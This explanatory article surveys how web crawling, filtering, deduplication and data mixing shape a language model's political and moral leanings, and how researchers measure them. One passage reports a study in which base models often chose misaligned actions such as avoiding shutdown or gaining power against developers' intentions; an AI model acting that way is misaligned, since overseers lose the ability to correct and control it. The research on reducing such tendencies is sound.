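# How Pretraining Data and Its Filtering Shape a Language Model's Values Before Alignment Tuning

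## What a base model is and how its training text is assembled

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, they run the program over trillions of words, most of them from the public web, and adjust its internal numbers until its predictions fit that text. In post-training, they tune it on example conversations and on judgements of better and worse answers, which produces the kind of assistant people chat with. Developers deliberately shape the model's behaviour in post-training, but by then it has already absorbed the politics, religion and prejudices of the people who wrote its pretraining text, except for whatever the developers' filters removed.

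A model's values here are dispositions, meaning measurable tendencies to favour some answers, judgements or actions over others on moral, political and social matters. If a model completes the words "Capping rents is a" with "mistake" in nine samples out of ten, it has a disposition in this sense. The evidence does not depend on whether the model believes anything about rents. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) use the narrower term "stance" for consistency in supporting or opposing a policy. They prefer it to "bias" because people often assume a bias needs correcting.

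### From tokens to an assistant

The unit of prediction is the token, which Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, define as the smallest unit of data for a language model. Usually it is a word or a piece of one. At each position in a document the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens that came before. Pretraining lowers a quantity called the loss:

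L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text and xₜ is the token at position t. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the tokens the author wrote. The formula doesn't measure truth or decency, so a token in a careless argument for a cruel policy counts as much as a token in a careful argument against it. Any preference among texts therefore has to come from which texts are included and how often each one appears.

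A base model is the model developers have at the end of pretraining. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on a quiz sheet. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) describe the later tuning on pairs of instructions and responses as the step that makes the model reply helpfully instead of simply continuing the input.

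Many developers now add midtraining between pretraining and post-training. This is a shorter period of the same text prediction on more selective material. The best-documented case is the Olmo 3 family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its data and intermediate models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtrained on 100 billion, and then trained on another 50 to 100 billion that included many long documents. In post-training, the model first learns to predict the text of example dialogues, then trains on pairs of answers in which one is better, and finally goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. For the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), all the training up to the finished base model took about 47 days,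 and post-training took about nine.

The training stages overlap. Roughly 14 billion of Olmo 3's 100 billion midtraining tokens are instruction data or worked reasoning, including reasoning generated by Google's Gemini and other finished assistants. A recent base model therefore learns from more than web text, and it picks up some of an assistant's manner before tuning officially begins.

### One page on its way into a corpus

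Suppose someone writes a blog post arguing that their city should cap rents. Projects differ in the order and detail of the steps that decide whether a model ever trains on it. Three of them give enough figures to follow the post along: Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3; RefinedWeb, which Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, built for the Falcon models; and FineWeb, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built at the company Hugging Face. (Guilherme Penedo is first author of both papers.)

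First a crawler has to find the post. Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, an open archive that has collected web pages since 2007. In 2023 it held around 250 billion pages and grew by three to five billion a month, according to Albalak and colleagues. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. This step produces each page's raw code and address. Dolma 3 begins with 252.6 billion such documents.

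A filter can remove a page based on its web address alone. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues dropped every page from a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, mostly adult or fraudulent. They had noticed that commonly used blocklists wrongly include popular blogging platforms, so a cruder list could remove the rent post without any program checking its text.

Text extraction turns a page's code into plain text, leaving out menus, advertisements and footers. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version, but its quality is poor. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models on the output of different extractors. Training on the ready-made text gave a score of 20.7 on a set of 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while training on text from two other extractors gave 24.1 and 24.5.

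Next, a small classifier estimates the language from sequences of characters. RefinedWeb keeps a page if the top language scores at least 0.65. C4, an older corpus from Google, requires 0.99 for English. A post with a few paragraphs of quoted Spanish might well pass the first threshold and fail the second. After this step, RefinedWeb retained 48% of the documents it started with.

Rule-based cleaning then looks at the form of the text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) lists the rules for C4. They kept only lines that end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark, and discarded pages with fewer than five sentences or with any curly bracket, since curly brackets usually mean program code. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues found that the punctuation rule alone removes around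 30% of tokens, so they replaced it with a milder one that removes about 10%. Both versions keep a blog post written in full sentences but may remove song lyrics or a chat log. After this stage, RefinedWeb had 23% of its documents left, and Dolma 3, which had been filtered by address, language and form, had 38.8 billion documents left.

Deduplication is meant to keep one copy of each cleaned page. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, FineWeb uses MinHash, which condenses each document's five-word sequences into 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if any group matches completely. Two documents that share a fraction s of their combined sequences are treated as duplicates with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% at s = 0.75 and about 5% at s = 0.5.

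Developers must choose how widely to deduplicate. When the FineWeb team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots of the web at once, the text that survived from an old snapshot was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They therefore deduplicated only within each snapshot, which cut the corpus from 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion (further rules cut it to 15 trillion). Dolma 3 deduplicates across everything, which cuts 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. If the rent post stays online for years, FineWeb can include copies of it from many snapshots, while Dolma 3 includes it once unless a later step repeats it.

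The quality filter scores each remaining page by its resemblance to examples of good text. Li and colleagues used instruction-style answers and popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five as examples, and kept the top 10% of pages. Someone has to choose these examples, and Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, name defining quality filters as one way developers' values enter a model. The RefinedWeb team used learned filters only for language, to avoid adding such biases. Dolma 3's classifiers sort pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 tiers of quality, leaving the decision about which pages to keep for later.

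Some pipelines include a toxicity filter, which removes pages that a classifier or word list marks as hateful, obscene or abusive. C4 drops any page containing even one word from a public list of bad words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without this step and found that it reduced the dataset from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. By these counts, the removed pages were on average about three times as long as those kept, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. The original Dolma used both rules and a classifier to filter toxic text, whereas RefinedWeb relies on blocking web addresses.

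Finally, developers mix the web text with other sources and decide how often to repeat each part. To set the proportions for Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a statistical model to their scores on tests of mathematics, code and question answering, and solved for the mixture with the best predicted score. That mixture gave much more weight to science and software pages than the web itself does. Within each topic, they dropped the lowest tiers and included the best pages up to seven times. So if the rent post is sorted into the pages on politics, its weight in training depends partly on how much political pages help a small model with those tests, and the process can change how much political text the model reads even if nobody involved has a view about politics.

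The finished mix has 5.93 trillion tokens: 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, and small shares of mathematics and Wikipedia. The web pages come from about 3.15 billion documents, one in every 80 that the crawl supplied, and a large part of the documents left out were copies. Training on this text for roughly one pass produces a base model.

### The corpora that recur

Most research on pretraining data uses the same few public collections. The Pile (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) differs from the others in that filtered Common Crawl pages make up only 18% of it. The research collective EleutherAI assembled it from 22 sources chosen for variety.

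| Corpus | Size | Contents | Models trained on it | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 156 billion tokens | Web pages from April 2019, cleaned by rules and a word list | T5, Switch Transformer | Dodge and colleagues |
| The Pile | 825 GiB | Web pages, books, biomedical papers, court opinions, code, Stack Exchange, Hacker News | Pythia | Gao and colleagues |
| RefinedWeb | 5 trillion tokens, of which 600 billion public | Web pages only | Falcon | Penedo and colleagues |
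| FineWeb | 15 trillion tokens | Web pages from 96 snapshots | Experimental models | Penedo and colleagues |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion tokens | The part of FineWeb that a classifier rates as educational | SmolLM2 | Penedo and colleagues |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion tokens, from a pool of 240 trillion | The top-scoring tenth of cleaned web pages | DCLM 7B, SmolLM2 | Li and colleagues |
| Dolma 3 | 5.9 trillion tokens, from a pool of 9.3 trillion | Web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematics | Olmo 3 | Ettinger and colleagues |

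Few models train on a single corpus. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that 84% of Falcon's training text came from the web and the rest from curated sources. For SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, Ben Allal and colleagues settled on 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM as the best blend of English web text, and added code and mathematics.

The table includes no leading commercial systems because the companies that make them do not publish their corpora. Most companies that release a model's parameters publicly also withhold its training text. Li and colleagues name Llama, Mistral and Gemma as examples, and *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the Allen Institute's first model with public parameters, describes the same practice. Penedo and colleagues, writing about FineWeb, describe such information as a closely guarded trade secret. Nearly all the evidence on how pretraining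 text affects a model's values therefore comes from open corpora and the mostly modest models that researchers train on them. Commercial corpora probably overlap heavily with the open ones because they also draw on the web, but outsiders cannot check what the companies license, add or filter.

### Audits and ablations

Researchers study these corpora in two ways. One is a dataset audit, which measures what a corpus contains or what a filter removes. Dodge and colleagues audited C4 by counting its websites and examining the pages that its word list had excluded. An audit doesn't require training a new model, and it can cover a corpus of any size by sampling. But it doesn't show how the text affects a model. If a corpus contains twice as much text for a policy as against it, a model trained on it may lean the same way, or it may mostly learn to tell from the opening lines which kind of document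 it is continuing.

Ceron and colleagues audit the political content of several corpora and find that it correlates strongly with the stances of the models trained on them. This is better evidence than a count, but the stances could come from the political documents themselves or from something correlated with them, such as the style of their sources.

A data ablation settles this more directly. Researchers train models that differ only in their training data and compare the results. In the FineWeb experiments, every model had 1.71 billion parameters, the same architecture and the same number of training tokens. The team trained two models on each version of the data, with different random samples and initial weights, and averaged their scores to reduce the effect of chance. The benchmarks tested knowledge and common sense, so researchers studying values need to use the same design with different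 tests.

Ablations tend to use small models because full training runs are expensive. A full run of SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, used around $250,000 of computing, and Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $2.75 million at rental prices. Researchers hope that results from small models carry over to larger ones, and for general ability they largely do. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of curating data and found that the scores of models with 400 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with those of models with 7 billion. This does not establish whether moral or political leanings also carry over.

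An ablation that keeps the total number of tokens fixed also replaces the text it removes. If researchers take out ten billion tokens of forum posts, they must add ten billion tokens of other text, and a change in the model's answers may come as much from the added text as from the removal.

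## How a mix of texts becomes a leaning, and how the leaning is measured

If a corpus contains arguments for both sides of a question, a base model trained on it will have some probability of producing each side. These probabilities depend on the proportions in the corpus and the prompt's wording. The answer a reader sees also depends on the method used to choose an answer from those probabilities.

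### Why training reproduces frequencies

The loss introduced above averages over every position in the corpus. It is easier to see what minimises it after grouping the positions that share the same preceding text, as *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) does. Say a context c occurs n(c) times among the T positions, and the token w comes next in a fraction f(w|c) of those cases. The same loss is then

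L = Σ_c (n(c)/T) · [ −Σ_w f(w|c) · log p(w|c) ]

and the bracket for each context splits into two terms:

−Σ f·log p = −Σ f·log f + Σ f·log(f/p)

The term −Σ f·log f depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The remaining term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals f. The loss therefore has a single minimum, at the corpus's own conditional distribution, as *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states in a proposition.

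Suppose the words "Capping rents is a" occur 100 times, followed by "necessity" 64 times and "mistake" 36 times. A model that gives these two words probabilities of 64% and 36% has an average loss of 0.653 (using natural logarithms). The loss is 0.693 for an even split and 0.896 for 90% on "necessity" and 10% on "mistake". A model that is certain of "necessity" has an infinite loss, because it gives no probability to "mistake", which does occur. So training pushes the model towards the proportions in the text, which may be neither balanced nor unanimous.

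No real model reaches this minimum. Saunshi and colleagues attribute this to limited data, limited model size and imperfect optimisation. A more basic difficulty is that most prompts longer than a few words never occur in the corpus, so the model has no frequencies to copy and has to extrapolate from texts that resemble the prompt.

### A mixture of writers

One way to describe this extrapolation is to treat the corpus as a mixture of kinds of source. For a prompt x, a continuation y and sources k,

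p(y|x) = Σ_k P(k|x) · p(y|x,k)

Here p(y|x,k) is the probability that a source of kind k would continue x with y, and P(k|x) is the probability that x came from such a source. Bayes' rule gives the second quantity:

P(k|x) = P(k)·p(x|k) / Σ_j P(j)·p(x|j)

A source therefore gets more weight the more common it is in the corpus and the more often it produces text like the prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used this form to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They proved that, for an idealised corpus, the weight on every wrong source shrinks exponentially as examples are added, provided the sources differ enough.

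Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles with no author labels. The network roughly reproduced this mix when it generated new articles: 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. Each article was mostly consistent with one author's beliefs. By the fifth token, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy.

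Andreas concludes that only the authors such a model imitates have beliefs about the propositions, and that the model as a whole has none. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this to large models, which it describes as learning to simulate the real people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in their training text. On this view, a base model's political leaning is how much weight it gives to each writer it can simulate, and a different prompt can change that weighting.

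### A worked example

Ceron and colleagues classified 473,837 English documents from Dolma 3 and found that 3.84% leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. The other 94% leaned neither way, so a politically neutral prompt will usually get a neutral continuation. If the prompt is equally likely in left-leaning and right-leaning documents, then among the continuations that do take a side, 3.84 / (3.84 + 2.17), or about 64%, will lean left.

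If the prompt includes a phrase that is four times as likely in right-leaning text as in left-leaning text ("death tax" for estate tax might be one), the left share becomes 3.84 / (3.84 + 4 × 2.17), or about 31%. A second phrase of the same strength, if it is independent evidence, lowers it to 10%.

| Wording of the prompt | Left share when sampling | Left share when always taking the likeliest answer |
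|---|---|---|
| Four times likelier in left-leaning text | 88% | 100% |
| Equally likely in both | 64% | 100% |
| Twice as likely in right-leaning text | 47% | 0% |
| Four times likelier in right-leaning text | 31% | 0% |
| Sixteen times likelier in right-leaning text | 10% | 0% |

The last column shows how much the measured leaning depends on the way answers are chosen. Sampling in proportion to the model's probabilities returns the 64–36 split. Lowering the "temperature", a sampling setting, exaggerates the differences between probabilities, so at 0.5 a one-word answer leans left 76% of the time. Always taking the most likely answer turns 64–36 into 100–0. A study that uses this method could report that a model always leans left, even though the model's training corpus has fewer than two left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

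This arithmetic assumes that all left-leaning documents agree on the question at hand, though an article that is left-leaning on policing may not cover rents. It also counts documents, while training counts tokens, so if right-leaning documents were twice as long, the 64% would fall to roughly 47%. The sample excluded the corpus's code and mathematics sections. The classifier also missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, which suggests that the true left share is somewhat higher. The example is useful for showing the direction and rough size of each effect, but a real model should not be expected to produce exactly these numbers.

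### Where counting goes wrong

Repetition is the simplest complication. The counts n(c) include every copy of a text, so a page that developers include seven times, as they did with the best pages in Dolma 3, has the weight of seven different pages. An audit that counts distinct documents or websites will get the proportions wrong unless it also counts the copies. (Ceron and colleagues sampled the finished mix, which should already reflect the repeats.)

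The order of the training data also matters, although the loss formula does not include it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, using the last 50 billion for midtraining. In some runs they added machine-written documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Adding these documents only during midtraining produced most of the benefit of adding them throughout. If order made no difference, text added at the same rate for only a tenth of the run would have about a tenth of the weight of text added throughout. A small midtraining corpus may therefore affect a model's dispositions far out of proportion to its size.

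The third complication, out-of-context learning, is harder to fit into the mixture formula. A model trained on statements about how someone behaves applies them to its own output in a different setting. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin doing so, so counting what usually follows similar prompts would not have predicted this result.

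Tice and colleagues tested a related effect in pretraining. They asked base models to choose between two actions for an AI assistant. One action was misaligned, meaning it served aims such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power against the developers' intentions. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 9% when the documents about well-behaved AI systems were added and made up about 1% of the training text. Many of those documents described situations similar to the test questions, so part of the drop could come from ordinary imitation. But the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on a separate set of questions for which the team had written no documents.

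This makes audits harder to interpret. An audit that counts arguments for and against rent caps would miss a news story reporting that chatbots tend to favour the caps. Enough such stories might change what a model writes when the prompt presents it as a chatbot.

### Getting an answer from a base model

Because a base model only continues text, researchers have to write prompts to which an answer is the natural continuation. Saunshi and colleagues give a simple case. To find out whether a film review is positive, append "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word. The same method works for a disposition:

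share for "mistake" = p("mistake") / (p("mistake") + p("necessity"))

For a numerical scale, researchers average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. They also need to check that the model is producing ratings at all. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, set a rule to exclude any rating where the digits 1 to 6 together received less than 20% of the probability. Tice and colleagues added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining to train their base models on the format. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but also makes the models less typical of base models.

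For a one-token answer, reading the probabilities directly takes a single run and gives the value that repeated sampling would converge on, as *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) points out. Some companies do not let outsiders see a model's probabilities, and then sampling is the only option. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses ten samples in such cases, which gives a rough estimate. If the true share is 64%, the estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

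Longer answers can express the same choice in many ways. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses a measure that adds up the probabilities of all responses s expressing an action a, then averages over a set Z of equivalent ways of asking the question:

p(a|x) = (1/|Z|) · Σ_z Σ_s p(s | z(x))

Nobody can list every possible response, so researchers sample some and classify them. Ceron and colleagues did this with 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites. They used six versions of each statement: the original, three paraphrases, a negation, and a rewording with the opposite meaning. With 12 prompt templates and 30 samples per prompt, they collected 2,160 answers per statement. The negated and reversed versions are meant to reveal whether a model agrees with whatever it reads. A score near 1 or −1 means that the model consistently supports or opposes a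 policy, and a score near 0 means that its answers vary between support and opposition.

A leaning can also be measured without asking the model a question. In one test set used in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026), the model continues the opening of a Wikipedia sentence about, say, an actress or an actor, and a program scores the continuation for sentiment and toxicity. This method suits a base model well, but the result depends on the scoring program.

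### Reading activations

Researchers can also look inside the model at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A common method starts with two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as whether they describe a breach of loyalty. Subtracting the average activation for one set from the average for the other gives a direction:

v = mean(activations for A) − mean(activations for B)

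A new text's position along v then serves as its score for that concept. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, built directions for five moral concerns this way. To test whether the directions affect behaviour, they added multiples of v to the activations during a run and measured any change in the model's ratings.

This method doesn't rely on the model's answers, but finding a direction for a concept doesn't show that the model has a preference about it. Andreas recounts an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, and raising or lowering its value changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. The unit represented the attitude of whichever reviewer the network was imitating, so it isn't evidence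 that the network liked the products. Similarly, a model whose activations distinguish loyalty from care may favour either or neither.

A model's activations can also differ from its answers. Wu and Shi asked a tuned model, Gemma 4 12B, about the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague's fraud to the authorities. They put the model's activations and its own ratings on a scale where 1 matched texts that state a motive outright and 0 matched texts that state its opposite. For duty, the activations scored 0.66 and the model's rating was 1.26. For intent to harm, the scores were 0.16 and 0.01, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap for duty may come from post-training, but testing that would require the same comparison in the base model.

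### Where the tests fail

The most common problem with base models is that they give no usable answer. Weeber and colleagues put survey questions about hiring, wages, housing and immigrants to five base models and six tuned ones. The base models gave invalid answers much more often, many of which listed several options without choosing one. Invalid answers also weakened Ceron and colleagues' results for the base model Pythia. The confidence interval for the correlation between Pythia's stances and those in its corpus ran from −0.09 to 0.93, which is compatible with no relationship or a very close one.

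How researchers handle invalid answers can change the finding. One earlier method leaves them out, and assigns a probability of one half when a question form gets no valid answers. That makes a model that failed to answer look evenly divided. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) keeps invalid answers as a separate category, which seems clearly better.

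Valid answers may still depend on the format. In a small synthetic test in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), swapping the order of "yes" and "no" changed the model's answer in 18 to 28 of 32 cases, depending on how the prompt presented the material. Answering at random would change about 16. Wording matters too. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five rewrites of each prompt and found that scores varied by 9.3% on a standard values questionnaire but by only 2.5% on decisions in concrete scenarios. That paper tested finished assistants, and base models may well be less stable.

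The usual remedy is to average over both orders of the options, which removes a constant preference for option A but may leave very little of the measured leaning. *GYROval* (2026) cites Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that models' survey answers move towards uniformly random once researchers adjust for order and labels. It also cites conflicting findings: one study found fairly consistent results between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and another found stronger cultural leanings after removing the fixed options. A score near 50–50 shouldn't be treated as evidence of moderation without checking that the model responds to the content of the options.

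The answer words themselves can bias the result. According to *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models tend to choose options that name popular things, whether researchers score one token or the whole answer. In the rent example, "mistake" could score higher than "necessity" partly because it is the more common word.

A model's forced choices may not predict what it does in other settings. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions* cites several studies in which first-token probabilities or forced choices differed substantially from the text the same models generated. But it also cites evidence that probabilities can reveal judgements a model does not reliably state when asked in words. The second point probably matters more for base models, since they are so poor at answering direct questions. Still, the best way to find out what a model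 will write in an essay about rent control is to have it write some essays on the subject.

Many of the questions come from surveys of people and are poorly suited to models. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reproduces ten of them, including one that asks whether the respondent has ever signed a petition. A base model has never signed one, so its answer can only reflect the sort of person the prompt suggests. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that the choice of prompting and sampling method can make a model look more or less similar to human respondents than it is. Even a model that matches the human average on each question may not link its answers the way people do. For example, it may give a strict answer to one moral question and a lax answer to a closely related one.

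These faults matter less in a data ablation than in a claim about a single model. If two models differ only in their training text and both favour option A, subtracting one score from the other removes most of that bias. The bias remains if the change in the data also affects how well a model handles the format. For instance, removing forum pages could remove much of a corpus's question-and-answer text, and the resulting model might score closer to chance on every political question only because it was worse at answering questions.

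## Which websites reach the training data

A crawler collects only part of the web, so the balance of a corpus starts to form before any filter runs. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. The pages it fetches depend on its operator's rule for choosing among known addresses and on whether website owners let it in.

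### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl, the archive behind most open corpora, is the work of a small Californian non-profit. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, describes its methods from interviews with its director and main crawl engineer. In August 2023 its database listed 25 billion addresses, and a monthly crawl stopped at about three billion pages. Since 2017 Common Crawl has chosen among addresses mainly by harmonic centrality, which measures how close a website is to all the others when one travels by links:

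H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The sum runs over every other site y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to x adds nothing. If ten sites link to a local newspaper and 200 more link to those ten, the newspaper gets 10 + 100 = 110 points from them. A domain with a high score is more likely to enter the crawl, and the crawler fetches more of its pages. The crawler also favours new addresses and ones it has not visited for some time.

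The formula favors well-linked sites regardless of what they publish. Baack argues that it is therefore more likely to leave out communities with little presence online.

Common Crawl's archive is a sample of the web. It has some Wikipedia articles, for example, but not the whole site. Common Crawl's staff told Baack that they do not know how large the web is, and they reject the common description of the archive as a copy of the internet. Most of the text is in English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), and about 23% of the page addresses were new to the archive. One month's crawl understates how much of a site the archive has, because the crawler returns less often to pages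 that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026).

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of the whole web that Common Crawl covers. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) estimates coverage for a much smaller target, using 15 crawls of German university websites made separately from Common Crawl. If each crawl catches a share c of the available pages, and a share α of pages survives each year, then the share of one crawl's addresses that reappears t years later should be c·αᵗ. The best fit was α = 0.73 and c = 0.46, so even a crawl that started from about 150 universities and collected 100 million records caught less than half of what it could have reached. The true figure may be lower, because the method assumes random sampling, and a crawler that keeps returning to the same well-linked pages produces extra overlap that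 inflates the estimate.

Common Crawl also doesn't cover sites more fully when more of their pages pass quality filters. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) found a correlation of −0.08 between how fully an early 2024 crawl covered each of 5.65 million hosts and the share of the host's pages that passed a quality filter. Ostendorff estimates that 58 million pages the crawler had discovered but not fetched would have passed the filter, assuming that they resemble the fetched pages from the same hosts. National and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories account for a disproportionate share of these pages. In a simulation with room for only a tenth of the pages, choosing hosts by centrality yielded 223 top-level domains (address endings such as .uk or .org), compared with 422 when choosing them at random. A crawl that follows links therefore probably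 draws on fewer countries than a random one of the same size.

### Who turns crawlers away

A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay out with robots.txt, a plain text file at the site's root address. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) explains that the convention dates from 1994 and that each set of rules names a crawler and lists what it may or may not visit. An owner can use the lines "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /" to ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay off the whole site. These lines don't apply to Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, which needs its own rule.

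*Google's AI advantage*, by the web security company Cloudflare, notes that a robots.txt file only expresses a preference and that a site needs a firewall to enforce it. But *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed these files, so the files are a fair guide to what those crawlers collect.

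Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in September 2025. They found that 10.6% of the sites blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's CCBot, and 4.0% blocked Google's ordinary search crawler. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. Over 14% of news and politics sites blocked it, compared with 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shopping sites.

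Among 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check has graded for political leaning and factual accuracy, 34.2% blocked GPTBot. A second comparison covered about 15,200 domains and used an existing score based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared links to them on Twitter.

| Basis of the grouping | Group | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet's politics, by rating | Neutral | 58.0% |
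| | Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| | Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| Outlet's factual reporting, by rating | High | 55.4% |
| | Mixed | 8.4% |
| | Low | 3.7% |
| Politics of those who share the site | Balanced | 18.5% |
| | Strongly Democratic | 7.3% |
| | Strongly Republican | 7.0% |

In both political groupings, sites in the centre block GPTBot more often than those on the left or right, but left and right differ only in the outlet ratings. Suppose neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets each publish a third of all news text, and blocking is unrelated to an outlet's size. At the blocking rates in the first three rows, the text still open to GPTBot would be 19% neutral, 37% left-leaning and 44% right-leaning. At the rates in the last three rows, the balanced share would fall only to 31%, and the two partisan shares would stay equal. The differences in the last three rows may be much smaller partly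 because those rows cover all kinds of websites.

The ratings for politics and accuracy also overlap, and the study doesn't separate them. An outlet with professional reporters is likely to be rated accurate and close to neutral, and it has articles worth protecting and lawyers to advise on protecting them. Commercial interest could explain much of the pattern, even if politics has no direct effect.

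The gap is recent. In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, 2.6% of domains with balanced audiences and 3.0% of those with partisan audiences blocked CCBot. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used archived robots.txt files to track reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Between September 2023 and May 2025, the share of reputable sites that blocked at least one AI crawler rose from 23% to nearly 60%, while the share of misinformation sites stayed below 10%. Both studies took their categories from Media Bias/Fact Check, so their agreement supports the counts but not the ratings.

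Their results also suggest that robots.txt somewhat exaggerates the difference between reputable and misinformation sites. Some sites refuse requests from AI crawlers at the server, whatever their robots.txt file contains. When the team sent requests under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites refused both, a much narrower gap than in robots.txt. Anyone who wants their text in training data, such as a state broadcaster, can leave their site open to crawlers.

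*AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news-industry standards body IPTC, gives 2026 figures for about 500 publishers. The AI-related crawler they block most often is Common Crawl's CCBot, at 41.3%, followed by ByteDance's crawler at 38.5% and GPTBot at 38.1%. About half of the publishers block no AI-related crawlers, and a quarter block more than 20. IPTC does not sort publishers by politics or accuracy, so its figures can't show whether the skew has persisted. They suggest that open corpora built on Common Crawl are losing at least as much news as any single company's crawler is.

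### Whether the corpora have changed

Blocking should eventually change the text that developers train on. To look for such a change, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the first FineWeb release from 2020 with one from 2025, each containing more than 170 billion tokens. The share of tokens from sources with high ratings for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from "hyperpartisan" right-wing sources rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and the share from hyperpartisan left-wing sources rose from 18.9% to 22.4%.

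These percentages almost certainly don't have the same denominator. If they did, hyperpartisan sources would have supplied 47% of FineWeb in 2025, while Ceron and colleagues found that only about 6% of the documents in Dolma 3 leaned left or right. The figures for factual reporting could plausibly be shares of all tokens. The hyperpartisan figures are more likely to be shares of the text from politically rated sites, though the paper doesn't say so.

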